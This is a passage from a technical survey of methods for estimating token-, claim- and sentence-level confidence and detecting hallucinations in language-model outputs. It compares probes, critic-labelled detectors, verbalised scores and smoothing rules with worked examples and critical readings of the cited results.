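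The opposite failure, an incorrect span with a low label, is more serious. Only 8.6% of the spans with labels below 0.5 were incorrect, but these spans are so numerous that they contain about 147 errors, roughly 40% of all the errors the annotators found. Zhang and colleagues describe these errors as falsehoods that the model repeats with confidence. Because their labels are low, training teaches the probe to score them as likely to be correct. The activations may contain some sign of uncertainty that doesn't show up in the samples, but this training doesn't reward the probe for detecting it.

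The low ECE of 0.013 likewise measures agreement with the labels from the samples, so it doesn't establish that a score of 0.1 means a 10% chance of being false.

### Checking names and dates on the web

Labels from outside the model can catch errors that the model repeats in every sample, such as a false date. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) uses Claude 4 Sonnet with web search to label entities, meaning names, dates, places, citations and similar details. Claude marks the entities in a response and classifies each one as supported, not supported or lacking sufficient information. The last two classes both count as invented.

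The simplest version of their probe is a weighted sum of the activations at one token, converted to a value between 0 and 1:

pᵢ = σ(w · hᵢ + b)

Here hᵢ is the list of activations at token i, w and b are the learned weights, and σ is the logistic function. An entity's score is the highest score of any of its tokens. In terms of confidence, this is the minimum rule for combining tokens, except that the probe learns in training to ignore words that are merely unusual.

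The training loss also comes to depend on only the highest token score in each entity. Training starts with a target for every token, because these targets are easier to learn from, and then shifts gradually to a loss that requires at least one high token score in a false entity and low scores for all tokens in a true one. In the phrase "born in 2002", perhaps only the last digits are false, so a loss that required a high score for every token of a false entity would train the probe to give high scores to "born" and "in" as well.

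The table shows the AUROC for Llama-3.3-70B. "Adapters" are small trainable additions to the model's layers. Semantic entropy measures how widely several sampled answers differ in meaning.

| Test set | Token entropy | Semantic entropy | Simple probe | Probe with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact, long factual texts | 0.712 | 0.714 | 0.867 | 0.905 |
| HealthBench, long medical texts | 0.647 | 0.604 | 0.873 | 0.906 |
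| TriviaQA, short answers | 0.842 | 0.810 | 0.948 | 0.983 |
| MATH, solutions to problems | 0.689 | 0.793 | 0.864 | 0.875 |

The methods based on uncertainty perform much worse on long texts than on short answers, while the probes' performance drops far less. For Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained only on short answers had an AUROC on long texts about 0.10 lower than probes trained on long texts, no matter how many short examples were used. The result on MATH is surprising because the training data contained no mathematical solutions, and such solutions don't consist of names and dates. Obeso and colleagues suggest that the probe has learned a more general sign of correctness.

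Unlike SpanUQ, this probe produces a score as soon as the model writes each token. The simple version leaves the model unchanged. The adapters change the model's output, but a penalty for departing from the original kept the change very small for Llama-3.1-8B. With this penalty, the probe's AUROC was 0.890.

A probe trained on one model also works on text from others, usually with an AUROC only 0.02 to 0.04 lower. This fits the definitions, since the truth of a statement, unlike a success probability, doesn't depend on the model. But all the probes did worse on text from larger models, perhaps because a small detecting model can't recognize facts it has never learned.

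Even the best probes aren't yet reliable enough for many uses. At a threshold that falsely flags 10% of real entities, they catch about 70% of invented ones. In a text with 80 real and 20 invented entities, they would correctly flag about 14 of the invented entities, miss the other 6, and falsely flag 8 real ones.

The labels contain many errors. A human annotator agreed with 84% of them in a sample of 50. In a test with mistakes planted in Wikipedia passages, the labeling procedure found 80.6% of the mistakes and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities. At those rates, if only one entity in ten were false, nearly two thirds of the "invented" labels would be wrong. The prompts were designed to produce many errors, so the real share is probably lower. Counting "insufficient information" as invented also penalizes true details that are hard to find online.

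Some errors have no false entity to mark. "Einstein supervised Marie Curie's doctorate" names two real people but asserts a false relation between them. The labeling model sometimes marks the whole phrase, but Obeso and colleagues acknowledge that their method isn't designed for such errors. SpanUQ's claims include relations, so the other samples could contradict this claim.

### Marking the wrong tokens in a solution

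In mathematical solutions, it can be hard to tell where one claim ends and the next begins. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by scoring every token. Its detector, TokenHD, is a separate small model that reads the question and the finished solution. TokenHD doesn't need the activations of the model that wrote the solution, so it also works with commercial models whose activations are private.

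Its labels come from four language models that act as critics. Each critic reviews a solution several times and marks passages as wrong, which gives, for each token, the share of that critic's reviews that flagged it. The token's label is a weighted average of the four shares. Min and colleagues set the weights by comparing the critics with stronger models on a small set of solutions. The weights matter because the critics differ greatly in quality. The combined labels had an F1 of 60.2 against the stronger models' annotations with equal weights, and 78.2 with fitted weights.

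Wrong tokens are rare, so a detector that gave every token a score of 0 would usually be right. The training loss therefore gives wrong tokens more weight. If 5% of the tokens are wrong, each wrong token gets a weight of 0.95 and each sound token gets 0.05, so the two groups have the same total weight. This helps the detector find errors, but its scores can no longer be read as probabilities, because the loss is lowest when a token with a 5% chance of being wrong gets a score of 0.5.

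The table shows results for Math-500, a set of competition-style problems, using annotations by GPT-5 and o3 as the ground truth. F1 combines the precision and recall of the flagged tokens in flawed solutions. The last column gives the share of tokens in sound solutions that the detector does not flag.

| Detector | F1 on flawed solutions | Unflagged in sound solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, untrained | 9.9 | 98.9 |
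| TokenHD, 0.6 billion parameters | 63.6 | 94.8 |
| TokenHD, 8 billion parameters | 64.6 | 98.7 |
| GPT-4.1, critic | 46.6 | 98.6 |
| QwQ-32B, critic | 55.1 | 99.8 |
| o4-mini, critic | 71.4 | 99.9 |

TokenHD outperforms three of the four critics that supplied its labels, presumably because the weighted average of their labels is better than most of the individual critics' labels. On this test set, the larger detector is hardly better than the smallest at locating errors, and mainly raises fewer false alarms. On flawed solutions from four math test sets, the 8-billion-parameter version had an AUROC between 0.874 and 0.900.

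The flawed solutions in the evaluation all contain an error that GPT-5 or o3 could locate, and the sound ones all end in the correct answer. The evaluation therefore leaves out some hard cases, where the answer is wrong but neither model could locate an error.

Performance also drops on text unlike the training data, which consisted of mathematical solutions by GPT-4o-mini. The F1 fell from 64.6 to 41.4 on Gemini-2.0-Flash's solutions to the same problems, and was 49.4 and 41.3 on two sets of programming tasks. Adding programming examples to the training data raised the programming scores to 73.6 and 70.2, but adding solutions by Gemini-2.0-Flash raised the F1 on that model's mathematics only to 42.5.

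Min and colleagues also compared TokenHD with process reward models, and it scored 30 to 57 points higher than one with 72 billion parameters. This gap is weaker evidence for TokenHD than it seems, because the test copied the process reward model's score for each step to every token of that step. If a step has 20 tokens and three are wrong, even a perfect judgment of the step wrongly flags the other 17.

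Marking where the errors were helped GPT-4o-mini only slightly in correcting them. Given up to three attempts to correct its own wrong solutions, the model succeeded in 16.9% of cases when told only that the answer was wrong, 19.9% with TokenHD's marks in the text, and 20.3% with marks from the stronger models. Better detection could hardly have helped more, since the model usually failed to fix errors even when they were marked.

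### Writing a score after every sentence

A model can also state its confidence in the text itself. *LoVeC* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025; ACL, July 2026) trains a model to write a confidence score from 0 to 10 after each sentence. A program can read the scores directly, and after training they require neither extra samples nor access to activations. Each score covers a whole sentence, a coarser unit than in the other methods, so the sentence about Curie would again get a single score.

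For the labels, a language model compares each sentence with Wikipedia pages or search results and rates its factual correctness, also from 0 to 10. Both numbers are then divided by 10. The training uses reinforcement learning, with a reward that depends on the confidence c and the correctness f of each sentence:

f log c + (1 − f) log(1 − c)

This is the cross-entropy loss for sampled labels with the sign reversed, so the reward is highest when a sentence's confidence equals its correctness. The model loses little reward for writing a false sentence (f = 0) if it assigns a low confidence. It loses 0.11 at a confidence of 0.1, 0.69 at 0.5 and 2.30 at 0.9. Rewards based on the plain or squared difference between confidence and correctness worked less well.

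A second version of the training, called DPO, uses pairs of texts that contain the same sentences. One text has the checked scores and the other has random wrong ones, and the model learns to prefer the text with the checked scores.

The table compares methods for Llama-3-8B on WildHallu, a set of topics from chatbot conversations. All methods score the same fixed text, sentence by sentence. The calibration error is a variant of ECE for graded correctness, and all values are percentages. LUQ compares the text with additional samples.

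| Method | Brier score | Calibration error | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting without training | 10.8 | 6.0 | 9.1 |
| LUQ | 14.5 | 21.5 | 56.8 |
| LoVeC, imitation of checked scores only | 9.1 | 15.2 | 51.1 |
| LoVeC, reward | 5.7 | 2.5 | 57.0 |
| LoVeC, pairs | 6.0 | 5.0 | 60.4 |

The untrained model has a better Brier score than LUQ, although it hardly ranks the sentences. Giving almost every sentence a score close to the average correctness would produce this result. LoVeC's improvement over LUQ is also mostly in calibration. Its gain in ranking is between 0.2 and 3.6 points here and on two other test sets that the training didn't use. Fitting a correction curve to LUQ's scores on the same labels would probably have closed much of the calibration gap, but the comparison doesn't include one.

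LoVeC's practical advantage is speed, since it finished the WildHallu test about 20 times faster than LUQ. Combining the two scores raised the rank correlation by about five points on average, so the stated number and the agreement among samples evidently each contain information that the other doesn't.

LoVeC is also relevant to a weakness of FineCE's written scores, which is that training on text penalizes a near miss as much as a distant one. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues examined which numbers the model assigned the highest probability after a correct sentence. After training with the reward, the order was 10, 9, 8, 7 and so on down to 0. After imitation alone, it was 10, 0, 1, 4. Training with the reward had led the model to treat 9 as close to 10, at least in the two sentences they examined.

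### Calibration claim by claim

A response can look well calibrated as a whole even if its individual claims aren't. Suppose a response has ten claims. Five have a confidence of 1.0, five have 0.6, and four in each group are true. The mean confidence and the share of true claims are both 0.8, so the response shows no overall calibration error. But confidence is 0.2 too high in the first group and 0.2 too low in the second.

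In *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) split long responses from seven models on three sets of questions into single factual claims. They found that calibration was worse for the claims than for whole responses. Scoring the claims separately also helped improve the scores for whole responses.

They also found that confidence changes over the course of a response. A change isn't an error if accuracy changes with it. But suppose confidence falls from 0.9 in the first half of a response to 0.7 in the second, while 80% of the claims are true in both halves. The average confidence is right, but early claims get too much trust and late ones too little. A single correction curve can't fix this if the same score corresponds to different accuracy early and late in the response. The correction would also have to depend on the claim's position.

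## Using later text to revise an earlier score

After the false line "12 + 18 + 21 = 50" in the mileage problem, the success probability was about 0.6, because the model corrected the mistake in some continuations. Suppose the next line of the answer shown to the user corrects it. The final answer is now almost certainly right and the earlier line is almost certainly false, but the probability of success from the prefix ending at that line is still about 0.6. Any rule for revising earlier scores has to specify which of these three probabilities it estimates.

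### Past text, sampled text and written text

Let Hₜ be the question plus the text up to position t, and Hₙ the question plus everything written so far. Three operations can produce a score for position t:

- Estimating from the past uses only Hₜ. FineCE's scorer works this way by default.
- Looking ahead uses Hₜ and several continuations that the model samples from it. The user never sees these continuations, and the result is still an estimate for Hₜ.
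- Smoothing uses the text that the model actually wrote after position t. The result is an estimate given Hₙ, for example the probability that a claim made at position t is true, given the whole text.

The first two methods can run while the model is writing, although looking ahead requires extra text. Smoothing has to wait until the later text exists. SpanUQ smooths implicitly, because each of its slots processes the whole response before it scores a span.

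### Word confidence in speech recognition

Smoothing is much older than language models that write long answers. A speech recognizer keeps its candidate transcripts in a lattice, a graph in which every arc is a word and every path is a possible transcript. Each path has a weight that reflects how well it fits the sound and how plausible the word sequence is. The confidence in a word is its posterior probability:

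confidence = weight of all paths through the word / weight of all paths

In an example with invented numbers, a recording begins with either "Austin" or "Boston", and the sound up to that point gives them weights of 0.45 and 0.55. The next word is clearly "Texas". The recognizer's language model gives "Texas" a probability of 0.2 after "Austin" and 0.01 after "Boston". Hearing "Texas" therefore raises the confidence in "Austin" from 0.45 to 0.45 × 0.2/(0.45 × 0.2 + 0.55 × 0.01) = 0.94.

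According to *Finding consensus in speech recognition*, such posteriors tend to be too high because a lattice contains only some of the possible transcripts. If the recognizer had dropped paths with a total weight of 0.03 in the example, the correct value would be 0.09/0.1255, or 0.72. A common remedy was to train a second estimator to convert the posteriors to unbiased probabilities of being correct.

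Later work replaced this estimator with neural networks that summarize the words before and after each word separately and compute its confidence score from both summaries. *Bi-Directional Lattice Recurrent Neural Networks for Confidence Estimation* (Li, Ness and colleagues, 2018) extends this from the single best transcript to whole lattices, so that competing words also get scores, and reports a significant improvement. *Confidence Estimation for Black Box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2019) describes a version that takes as input each word's posterior and the mean and spread of the posteriors of all words that overlap it in time. The training labels come from aligning the recognizer's output with human transcripts.

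The later words help the recognizer because the speaker knew which city they meant, and the recorded sound of "Texas" gives some evidence of which one it was. When a language model writes "Boston" and then continues, the later words come from the same model, so they may not add any information about which city is right.

### Backward confidence integration

FineCE's backward confidence integration (BCI) uses later text to revise earlier scores. Han and colleagues argue that a score based only on a partial answer is easily biased because it leaves out later text. This isn't true of the success probability itself, which is a martingale, meaning that its current value already equals the average of its future values. A perfect scorer would therefore need no later text. But a trained scorer makes errors, and averaging its scores can reduce these errors.

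At a check position j, BCI works as follows:

1. The scorer rates the text written so far.
2. The model samples w continuations that run to the next check position.
3. The scorer rates the text with each of these continuations, and the process repeats from there until it is d check positions ahead.
4. Starting from the furthest position, the procedure replaces each score with a weighted average of itself and the mean revised score of its continuations.

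The integration width w is the number of continuations, the integration depth d is how far they reach, and α is the weight of the original score. The printed equation doesn't define this consistently. It uses the index j on one side where it uses h on the other, its sum over the samples b has no b inside it, and its last case defines the revised score in terms of itself. The following version is a reconstruction that follows the description in the text. C(s) is the scorer's value for a text s at position h, C′ is the revised value, and s_b is s plus its b-th continuation:

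C′(s) = α C(s) + (1 − α) × (1/w) Σ_b C′(s_b), if h < j + d

C′(s) = C(s), if h = j + d

Suppose the current score is 0.9 and four continuations score 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, with a mean of 0.5. With equal weights (α = 0.5) and a depth of 1, the revised score is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7. With a depth of 2, the later scores are revised first. If the scores two positions ahead average 0.4, the mean one position ahead becomes 0.45 and the revised score is 0.675.

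The gap between the scores of 0.9 and 0.5 suggests that the scorer is wrong about the prefix, the continuations or both. If both scores were accurate, the gap would have to come from an unlucky sample of continuations. When the true success probability is 0.9, at most two of four continuations would be right only about 5% of the time, even if each had run far enough to be certainly right or wrong.

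#### Which errors averaging removes

How much BCI can help depends on whether the scorer makes the same error repeatedly. Suppose its errors are independent from one text to the next and have a standard deviation of 0.2. The true success probabilities of the continuations also vary, with a standard deviation of 0.3. The mean of four later scores then misses the current success probability by a typical

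√((0.2² + 0.3²)/4) = 0.18

This is hardly better than the current score's typical error of 0.2. But averaging the two reduces the typical error to 0.13, because their errors partly cancel.

The assumption of independence is optimistic, because the same scorer reads the same question and opening every time. If it overestimates the model's chances on a certain kind of problem by 0.2, it will probably do so in all four continuations, and the revised score will also be 0.2 too high.

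FineCE's later scores are not generally more accurate than its earlier ones. In the main results, its ECE just before the last paragraph was lower than after the first in only 9 of the 18 combinations of model and dataset, and its AUROC was higher in 11. The scores for finished answers, however, were better than those after the first paragraph on both measures in all 18. This suggests that running the continuations to the end and averaging their final scores might work better than looking one or two paragraphs ahead, but Han and colleagues don't test that variant.

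#### The ablation

Han and colleagues varied the depth and width of BCI for Llama2-7B and Llama2-13B on GSM8K and CommonsenseQA, and measured the ECE of the score after the first paragraph. For Llama2-7B on CommonsenseQA, the ECE fell from 15.3 to 12.6 as the depth increased from 0 to 2. Increasing the width from 0 to 4 lowered the ECE by up to 15% on CommonsenseQA. They report improvements for both models on both datasets, with larger gains for Llama2-13B.

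This evidence is encouraging but thin. Both models come from the 2023 Llama 2 family, and FineCE's main results, on six datasets, did not use BCI. The paper also reports two values for Llama2-13B's first-paragraph ECE on CommonsenseQA that differ by 8.5 points without explanation, and the gain of 2.7 points is small by comparison. The paper doesn't give error bars for the ablation or a value for α.

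The ablation reports only ECE, so it doesn't show what caused the improvement. Averaging pulls extreme scores towards the middle, which alone lowers the ECE of an overconfident scorer. A correction curve fitted to a few labeled answers could have had the same effect without any sampling. If BCI also ranks prefixes better, it would raise the AUROC, which a correction curve cannot do.

The amount of extra generation is also unclear. If every continuation branches again, a width of 4 and a depth of 2 require 4 + 16 = 20 additional passages for each check position. But Han and colleagues describe the width, w, as the number of sampled paths, and four paths that don't branch would need only eight passages. Each passage also needs its own written score.

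### When the continuation is the answer itself

With a width of 1, the single continuation could be the answer the model goes on to write. This would take almost no extra compute, but it would change what the score measures.

In the earlier martingale example, the success probability starts at 0.6. It rises to 0.7 after a good step, which follows in 80% of cases, and falls to 0.2 after a bad one. If the bad step occurs, BCI with equal weights revises the earlier score from 0.6 to 0.4. This makes the score a worse estimate for the prefix, because 0.6 was exactly right and the bad step happened by chance. Over many answers, the revised scores still average 0.6, but their variation around it only adds error.

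Revising the score does improve the prediction for this particular answer. Always using 0.6 gives an expected squared error of 0.24. The halfway values, 0.65 after a good step and 0.4 after a bad one, reduce it to 0.21, but using the latest score, 0.7 or 0.2, reduces it to 0.20. So if the scores are accurate, the latest score alone predicts whether the answer will be right better than a mix of old and new scores. If they are inaccurate, mixing in older scores may still reduce noise.

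If an early score is revised using later text from the actual answer, it will agree better with the outcome than a score the system could have given at the time. It would be wrong to count this as better early warning when evaluating the system. BCI's sampled continuations avoid this problem as long as they are independent of the answer being evaluated.

Later text can legitimately change the confidence estimate for a claim the answer has already made. Whether "12 + 18 + 21 = 50" is true doesn't depend on what the model writes next, but the next line can be evidence about it.

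### Smoothing token scores in both directions

*CORTEX* (Furumai, Haruta and colleagues, 2026) smooths token scores in retrieval-augmented generation, where a search system finds documents and the language model receives them with the question and should base its answer on them. CORTEX estimates whether the documents support each token. Its scores run opposite to confidence, with 1 for unsupported text.

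A language model with accessible activations processes the finished answer twice, once with the documents and once without them. The difference between the two sets of activations at token i is Δhᵢ. Including the documents should change the activations coherently at tokens they support, and more weakly or less coherently at tokens they don't support.

This can penalize later steps of an argument. Once the answer has stated a fact from the documents, a conclusion drawn from it may depend mostly on that earlier sentence. The method therefore also computes

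cᵢ = Δhᵢ − Σⱼ αᵢⱼ Δhⱼ

where the sum runs over earlier tokens of the answer and αᵢⱼ is the attention that token i gives to token j. A small neural network turns Δhᵢ and cᵢ into a raw score sᵢ. All of this uses only the documents and the text up to token i.

#### The forward and backward calculation

Later text comes in through the last step, label-persistence smoothing. It assumes that each token has a hidden label, supported or unsupported, and that neighbouring tokens have the same label with probability p. The calculation goes through the answer once in each direction. The forward values Fᵢ combine the score of token i with everything before it:

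Fᵢ(1) = sᵢ × [p Fᵢ₋₁(1) + (1 − p) Fᵢ₋₁(0)]

Fᵢ(0) = (1 − sᵢ) × [p Fᵢ₋₁(0) + (1 − p) Fᵢ₋₁(1)]

Here 1 stands for unsupported and 0 for supported. At the first token, the forward values are half of s₁ and half of 1 − s₁. The backward values Bᵢ collect the evidence from everything after token i:

Bᵢ(1) = p sᵢ₊₁ Bᵢ₊₁(1) + (1 − p)(1 − sᵢ₊₁) Bᵢ₊₁(0)

Bᵢ(0) = p(1 − sᵢ₊₁) Bᵢ₊₁(0) + (1 − p) sᵢ₊₁ Bᵢ₊₁(1)

Both backward values are 1 at the last token. The smoothed score is

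Fᵢ(1) Bᵢ(1) / [Fᵢ(1) Bᵢ(1) + Fᵢ(0) Bᵢ(0)]

Suppose three tokens have raw scores of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.9, and the persistence p is 0.9. These are the values for the middle token:

| | Unsupported | Supported |
|---|---|---|
| Forward value of the first token | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Forward value of the middle token | 0.4 × (0.9 × 0.45 + 0.1 × 0.05) = 0.164 | 0.6 × (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.45) = 0.054 |
| Backward value of the middle token | 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 | 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18 |

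The middle token's score is 0.164/(0.164 + 0.054) = 0.75 when calculated from the first two tokens. Adding the third token raises it to 0.164 × 0.82/(0.164 × 0.82 + 0.054 × 0.18) = 0.93. The raw score of 0.4 suggested that the middle token was probably supported, but the high scores of its two neighbours outweigh it.

Smoothing can also remove a correct warning. With scores of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 and the same persistence, the middle score falls to 0.16. If the middle token is a wrong digit in an otherwise accurate sentence, smoothing hides the error.

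#### CORTEX's results

The ablation ran on the question-answering part of RAGTruth, with Qwen3-8B as the reading model. Average precision (AP) summarizes how many of the highest-scoring items are unsupported. A random ranking's AP equals the share of unsupported items, which is probably about 5% for tokens here. An answer's score is the highest of its token scores.

| Version | Token AP | Token AUROC | Answer AP | Answer AUROC |
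|---|---|---|---|---|
| Δh only | 0.473 | 0.907 | 0.604 | 0.885 |
| Δh and c | 0.534 | 0.916 | 0.691 | 0.901 |
| Δh, c and smoothing | 0.594 | 0.937 | 0.760 | 0.908 |

Smoothing raised the token AP by about as much as the correction for earlier tokens did. It also raised the AP of two other detectors on the same data. SAPLMA, a probe on the model's activations, went from 0.418 to 0.508, and RAGLens, which selects interpretable features from activations, went from 0.458 to 0.507. CORTEX without smoothing still did better than either detector with smoothing.

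However, the ablation removes smoothing altogether. It doesn't include a version with only the forward pass, so it can't show how much of the gain comes from later tokens and how much from earlier ones.

Part of the gain may also come from how the annotators marked errors. They marked whole passages, so a method that fills gaps between high scores will match their labels better even if some tokens in a passage are harmless. The second benchmark, HalluRAG, goes further and labels whole sentences. With smoothing, RAGLens reached an AP of 0.767 there with Qwen and 0.742 with Mistral, slightly ahead of CORTEX's 0.752 and 0.730.

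For token scores, Furumai and colleagues set the persistence to 0.993, which gives an average run of about 143 tokens with the same label. Values between 0.99 and 0.995 worked about equally well. For whole answers they used 0.93, or runs of about 14 tokens, because strong smoothing can distort the highest score. In one of their examples, smoothing joined several separate unsupported fragments into a single long passage. The passage directs the reader to the right region, but the reader also has to check the supported text between the fragments.

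The smoothed values are also not obviously calibrated. The formula treats each token's score as separate evidence, although the scores come from the same model reading the same passage. If five neighbouring tokens each score 0.6 and must share one label, the formula gives 0.88. If all five scores reflect the same weak signal, 0.6 would be closer to the truth. Furumai and colleagues report rankings, for which calibration matters less, but no calibration measures.

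### Rules that use only earlier steps

Mao, Bisliouk and colleagues (2025), in *Temporalizing Confidence*, adjust the confidence of reasoning steps without looking at later ones. They assume that a sudden rise in confidence after an uncertain step is often misleading, and they propose four rules. The table compares the rules on the scores 0.9, 0.4 and 0.9, now read as confidence. It uses invented settings: a margin of 0.1, a threshold of 0.5 and equal weights.

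| Rule | Effect on a score | Third score becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Causal minimum | It can exceed the lowest earlier score only by the margin | 0.50 |
| Exponential decay | It is mixed with the earlier scores | 0.67 |
| Monotonic penalty | A rise from below the threshold counts only half | 0.65 |
| Guarded | After a score below the threshold, it can exceed the threshold only by the margin | 0.60 |

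All four rules lower the third score and leave the middle one at or near 0.4, whereas smoothing in both directions would raise the middle score to 0.93. The right treatment depends on the text. If the middle step is an error that the last step builds on, a low cap on the last score is appropriate. If the last step corrects the error, the success probability has risen, but the causal minimum rule will keep the score low for the rest of the solution. A martingale can rise sharply after a low value, so a rise alone does not indicate a mistake.

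The test used Qwen-7B on 432 multiple-choice mathematics questions from Chinese university entrance exams, plus two rewritten versions of each. When confidence came from token probabilities, a plain average over the steps gave an ECE of 0.141, and the causal minimum rule gave 0.107. The standard deviations over three runs were 0.062 and 0.048, so the difference could be due to chance. When confidence came from the model's self-evaluation, the rule lowered the ECE from 0.542 to 0.486. Histogram binning, which replaces each score with the accuracy observed among similar scores, gave an ECE of 0.095.

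These models were heavily overconfident, and three of the rules can only lower a score. The fourth, exponential decay, divides the sum of the earlier scores by their number plus one, so it also lowers most scores. For example, three equal scores of 0.8 become 0.67 at the third step. Multiplying every score by a constant below 1 might have produced similar gains.

Mao and colleagues then convert the adjusted sequence to a single score using signal temporal logic, a formal language for requirements on values that change over time. One requirement is that confidence should never drop abruptly, and the score measures the margin by which the sequence satisfies it. Combined with exponential decay, this score had the best ECE in the study, 0.056. The same combination has a Brier score of 0.253 in the paper's table, slightly worse than the 0.25 obtained by always giving a confidence of 0.5. The main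 text lists the Brier score as 0.056, apparently repeating the ECE by mistake. The low ECE therefore doesn't mean that the score distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

### Confidence against a complete draft

A model that doesn't write from left to right can score every token against text on both sides. In *Posterior Refinement*, Agarwal, Shah and colleagues (2026) have their model, FMLM+, turn random noise at all positions into a complete draft at once. Each token's confidence is the highest probability the model assigns at that position. The procedure keeps all tokens whose confidence is above a threshold, or a minimum number if too few pass it, replaces the rest with new noise, and drafts them again.

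They compare this with confidence computed before the other tokens exist, using an empty Sudoku grid that the model has to fill in any valid way. Before anything is in the grid, each digit is possible in each cell, so a low confidence only reflects that there are many valid solutions. If the model then fills several cells independently, the digits will often clash. Once there is a full draft, a low confidence can mark a digit that conflicts with the others. The table shows the percentage of valid grids for different numbers of model evaluations:

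| Confidence from | 3 | 9 | 27 | 81 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial grid | 0 | 0 | 0 | 98.8 |
| Complete draft | 22.2 | 87.1 | 98.8 | 99.6 |

With 81 evaluations, the model can fill the 81 cells one at a time, and the two methods perform almost equally. The draft-based method's advantage appears when the model fills many cells at once. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the confidence score, because the draft-based method also generates its digits jointly instead of choosing each one separately.

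Sudoku is unusually favourable to this kind of score, because a grid without conflicts is correct. A biography can be free of contradictions and still give the wrong year for a prize. The experiments are also small, and FMLM+ reached only 19% on GSM8K. The procedure never changes a token it has kept, so a wrong token with high confidence stays in the text. Agarwal and colleagues suggest revising kept tokens as a possible extension.

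### What later text can show about an earlier claim

Suppose a model writes that Curie won her first Nobel Prize in 1901 and then continues for another page. The facts about Curie influence that page only through the model's training and the prompt. An observer who already knew exactly what the model would write after any prefix would therefore get no new evidence about the date from the page.

Real scorers don't have that knowledge, so the page can tell them something about the model. If a later sentence gives 1903 as the year of the same prize, at least one of the dates is wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first date had an 80% chance of being correct, and that the model later contradicts 5% of its correct dates and 30% of its false ones. After a contradiction, the chance that the first date is correct falls to

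0.8 × 0.05/(0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.3) = 0.4

If no contradiction appears, the score rises only to 0.84. Consistency is weak evidence here because models are mostly consistent whether or not they are right.

There is evidence that models build consistently on their errors. Ma and colleagues' calibration errors for GSMHard suggest that Llama-3.1-8B gave its final-answer tokens probabilities close to 1 even though most of the answers were wrong.

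Smoothing can raise the confidence in an error when later steps are consistent with it. Suppose "12 + 18 + 21 = 50" has a confidence of 0.4. The next two lines correctly divide 50 by 3 and round the result to 17, each with a confidence of 0.9. Applying CORTEX's formula to the three lines with a persistence of 0.9 raises the confidence in the false sum to 0.83. The formula assumes that correct and incorrect text come in runs, which suits marked passages in an essay better than a derivation, where a valid step can follow a false one.

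A new answer sampled from the question alone isn't influenced by the earlier error, but it will still repeat errors that the model makes every time, such as those that SpanUQ's labels miss. A continuation of text that already contains the false claim is presumably even less likely than a new sample to contradict it.

However, the strong model in Ding and colleagues' comparison corrected some of its mistakes, and in the *Prefix Consistency* test, correct answers recurred more often than incorrect ones. Continuations therefore contain information about correctness, but how much depends on whether the model can detect the particular error.

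Later text can be more informative in mathematics than in a biography, because the problem contains everything needed to check the result. The model can add the three distances again in a different order, or subtract 21 from the total and see whether 30 remains. This doesn't help if the model copies the earlier total or repeats the same mistake.

Tool results can bring in evidence from outside the model. If a calculator returns 51, the line with 50 is wrong, however confident the model was in it. Likewise, a reliable page that gives the date as 1903 refutes 1901. In Li, Shung and Stadie's case of the newborn, the biopsy supplied this outside evidence. A revision rule should therefore treat a tool's output differently from the model's own sentences. It should also check the tool's input, because if the model uses a calculator to divide the wrong total, 50, by 3, the quotient will be correct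 and the error in the total will go undetected.

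## Choosing where to check, and acting on the result

A scorer can produce a confidence score after any token, but each check takes computation, and a low score helps only if the system can still act on it. The designer therefore has to choose where to check and what the system does when confidence is low.

### Cost, delay and complete statements

Suppose a model writes a 12,000-token solution and makes an error at token 3,010. With a check every 3,000 tokens, the earliest warning comes at token 6,000, after the model has built on the error for almost 3,000 tokens. Checking every 30 tokens could catch the error at token 3,030, but that takes 400 checks instead of four.

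The amount of computation needed for 400 checks depends on the scorer. A probe adds little because it uses activations the model has computed anyway. FineCE's scorer has to process the text and generate a number. Its prompt puts the request for a score after the question and the steps, so a system that stores the scorer's intermediate results only has to process the new text and the request at each check. Without stored results, 400 checks over a 12,000-token solution would require processing about 2.4 million tokens.

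An early check also has less text to assess. The fragment "The total number of miles driven is 12 +" contains nothing to check, but a few tokens later there is a sum that may be wrong. The effect can be large. *GrACE* reads confidence from a special token, and with Llama2-7B on TriviaQA, its AUROC was 0.842 when that token came after the answer and 0.557 when it came directly after the question.

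### FineCE's three rules

Han and colleagues propose three rules for placing the checks:

- Paragraph ends: the scorer rates the text whenever a paragraph is complete.
- Fixed intervals: it rates the text after a set number of tokens, 30 in the experiment.
- High entropy: it rates the text when the entropy of the next-token distribution exceeds a threshold.

They compared the rules on Llama2-13B. The last column gives the share of the answer that comes before the check position, which is apparently the first check position.

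| Questions | Rule | ECE at first check | Average ECE | Text before the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Paragraph ends | 9.8 | 7.7 | 30.4% |
| GSM8K | High entropy | 13.2 | 7.7 | 10.0% |
| GSM8K | Fixed intervals | 13.1 | 10.8 | 23.5% |
| CommonsenseQA | Paragraph ends | 26.8 | 13.0 | 22.0% |
| CommonsenseQA | High entropy | 27.1 | 18.8 | 7.0% |
| CommonsenseQA | Fixed intervals | 24.2 | 20.7 | 34.7% |
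| TriviaQA | Paragraph ends | 17.2 | 14.5 | 28.5% |
| TriviaQA | High entropy | 18.5 | 15.4 | 13.4% |
| TriviaQA | Fixed intervals | 20.0 | 18.0 | 34.1% |

Checking at paragraph ends gives the lowest average ECE on two of the three datasets and ties with the entropy rule on GSM8K. Han and colleagues attribute this to a finished paragraph expressing a complete meaning. They recommend the entropy rule for more complex tasks, but the table doesn't support that, because its average ECE is never lower than that of paragraph ends.

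The rules also differ in when and how often they check, but the paper doesn't give the number of checks per answer. If 30 tokens are 23.5% of a GSM8K answer, a typical answer has about 130 tokens, and the CommonsenseQA and TriviaQA answers have just under 90. The interval rule therefore makes two to four checks per answer. A fair comparison would give each rule the same number of checks. It would also report how well the scores rank the answers, because the table contains only ECE.

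#### The entropy threshold

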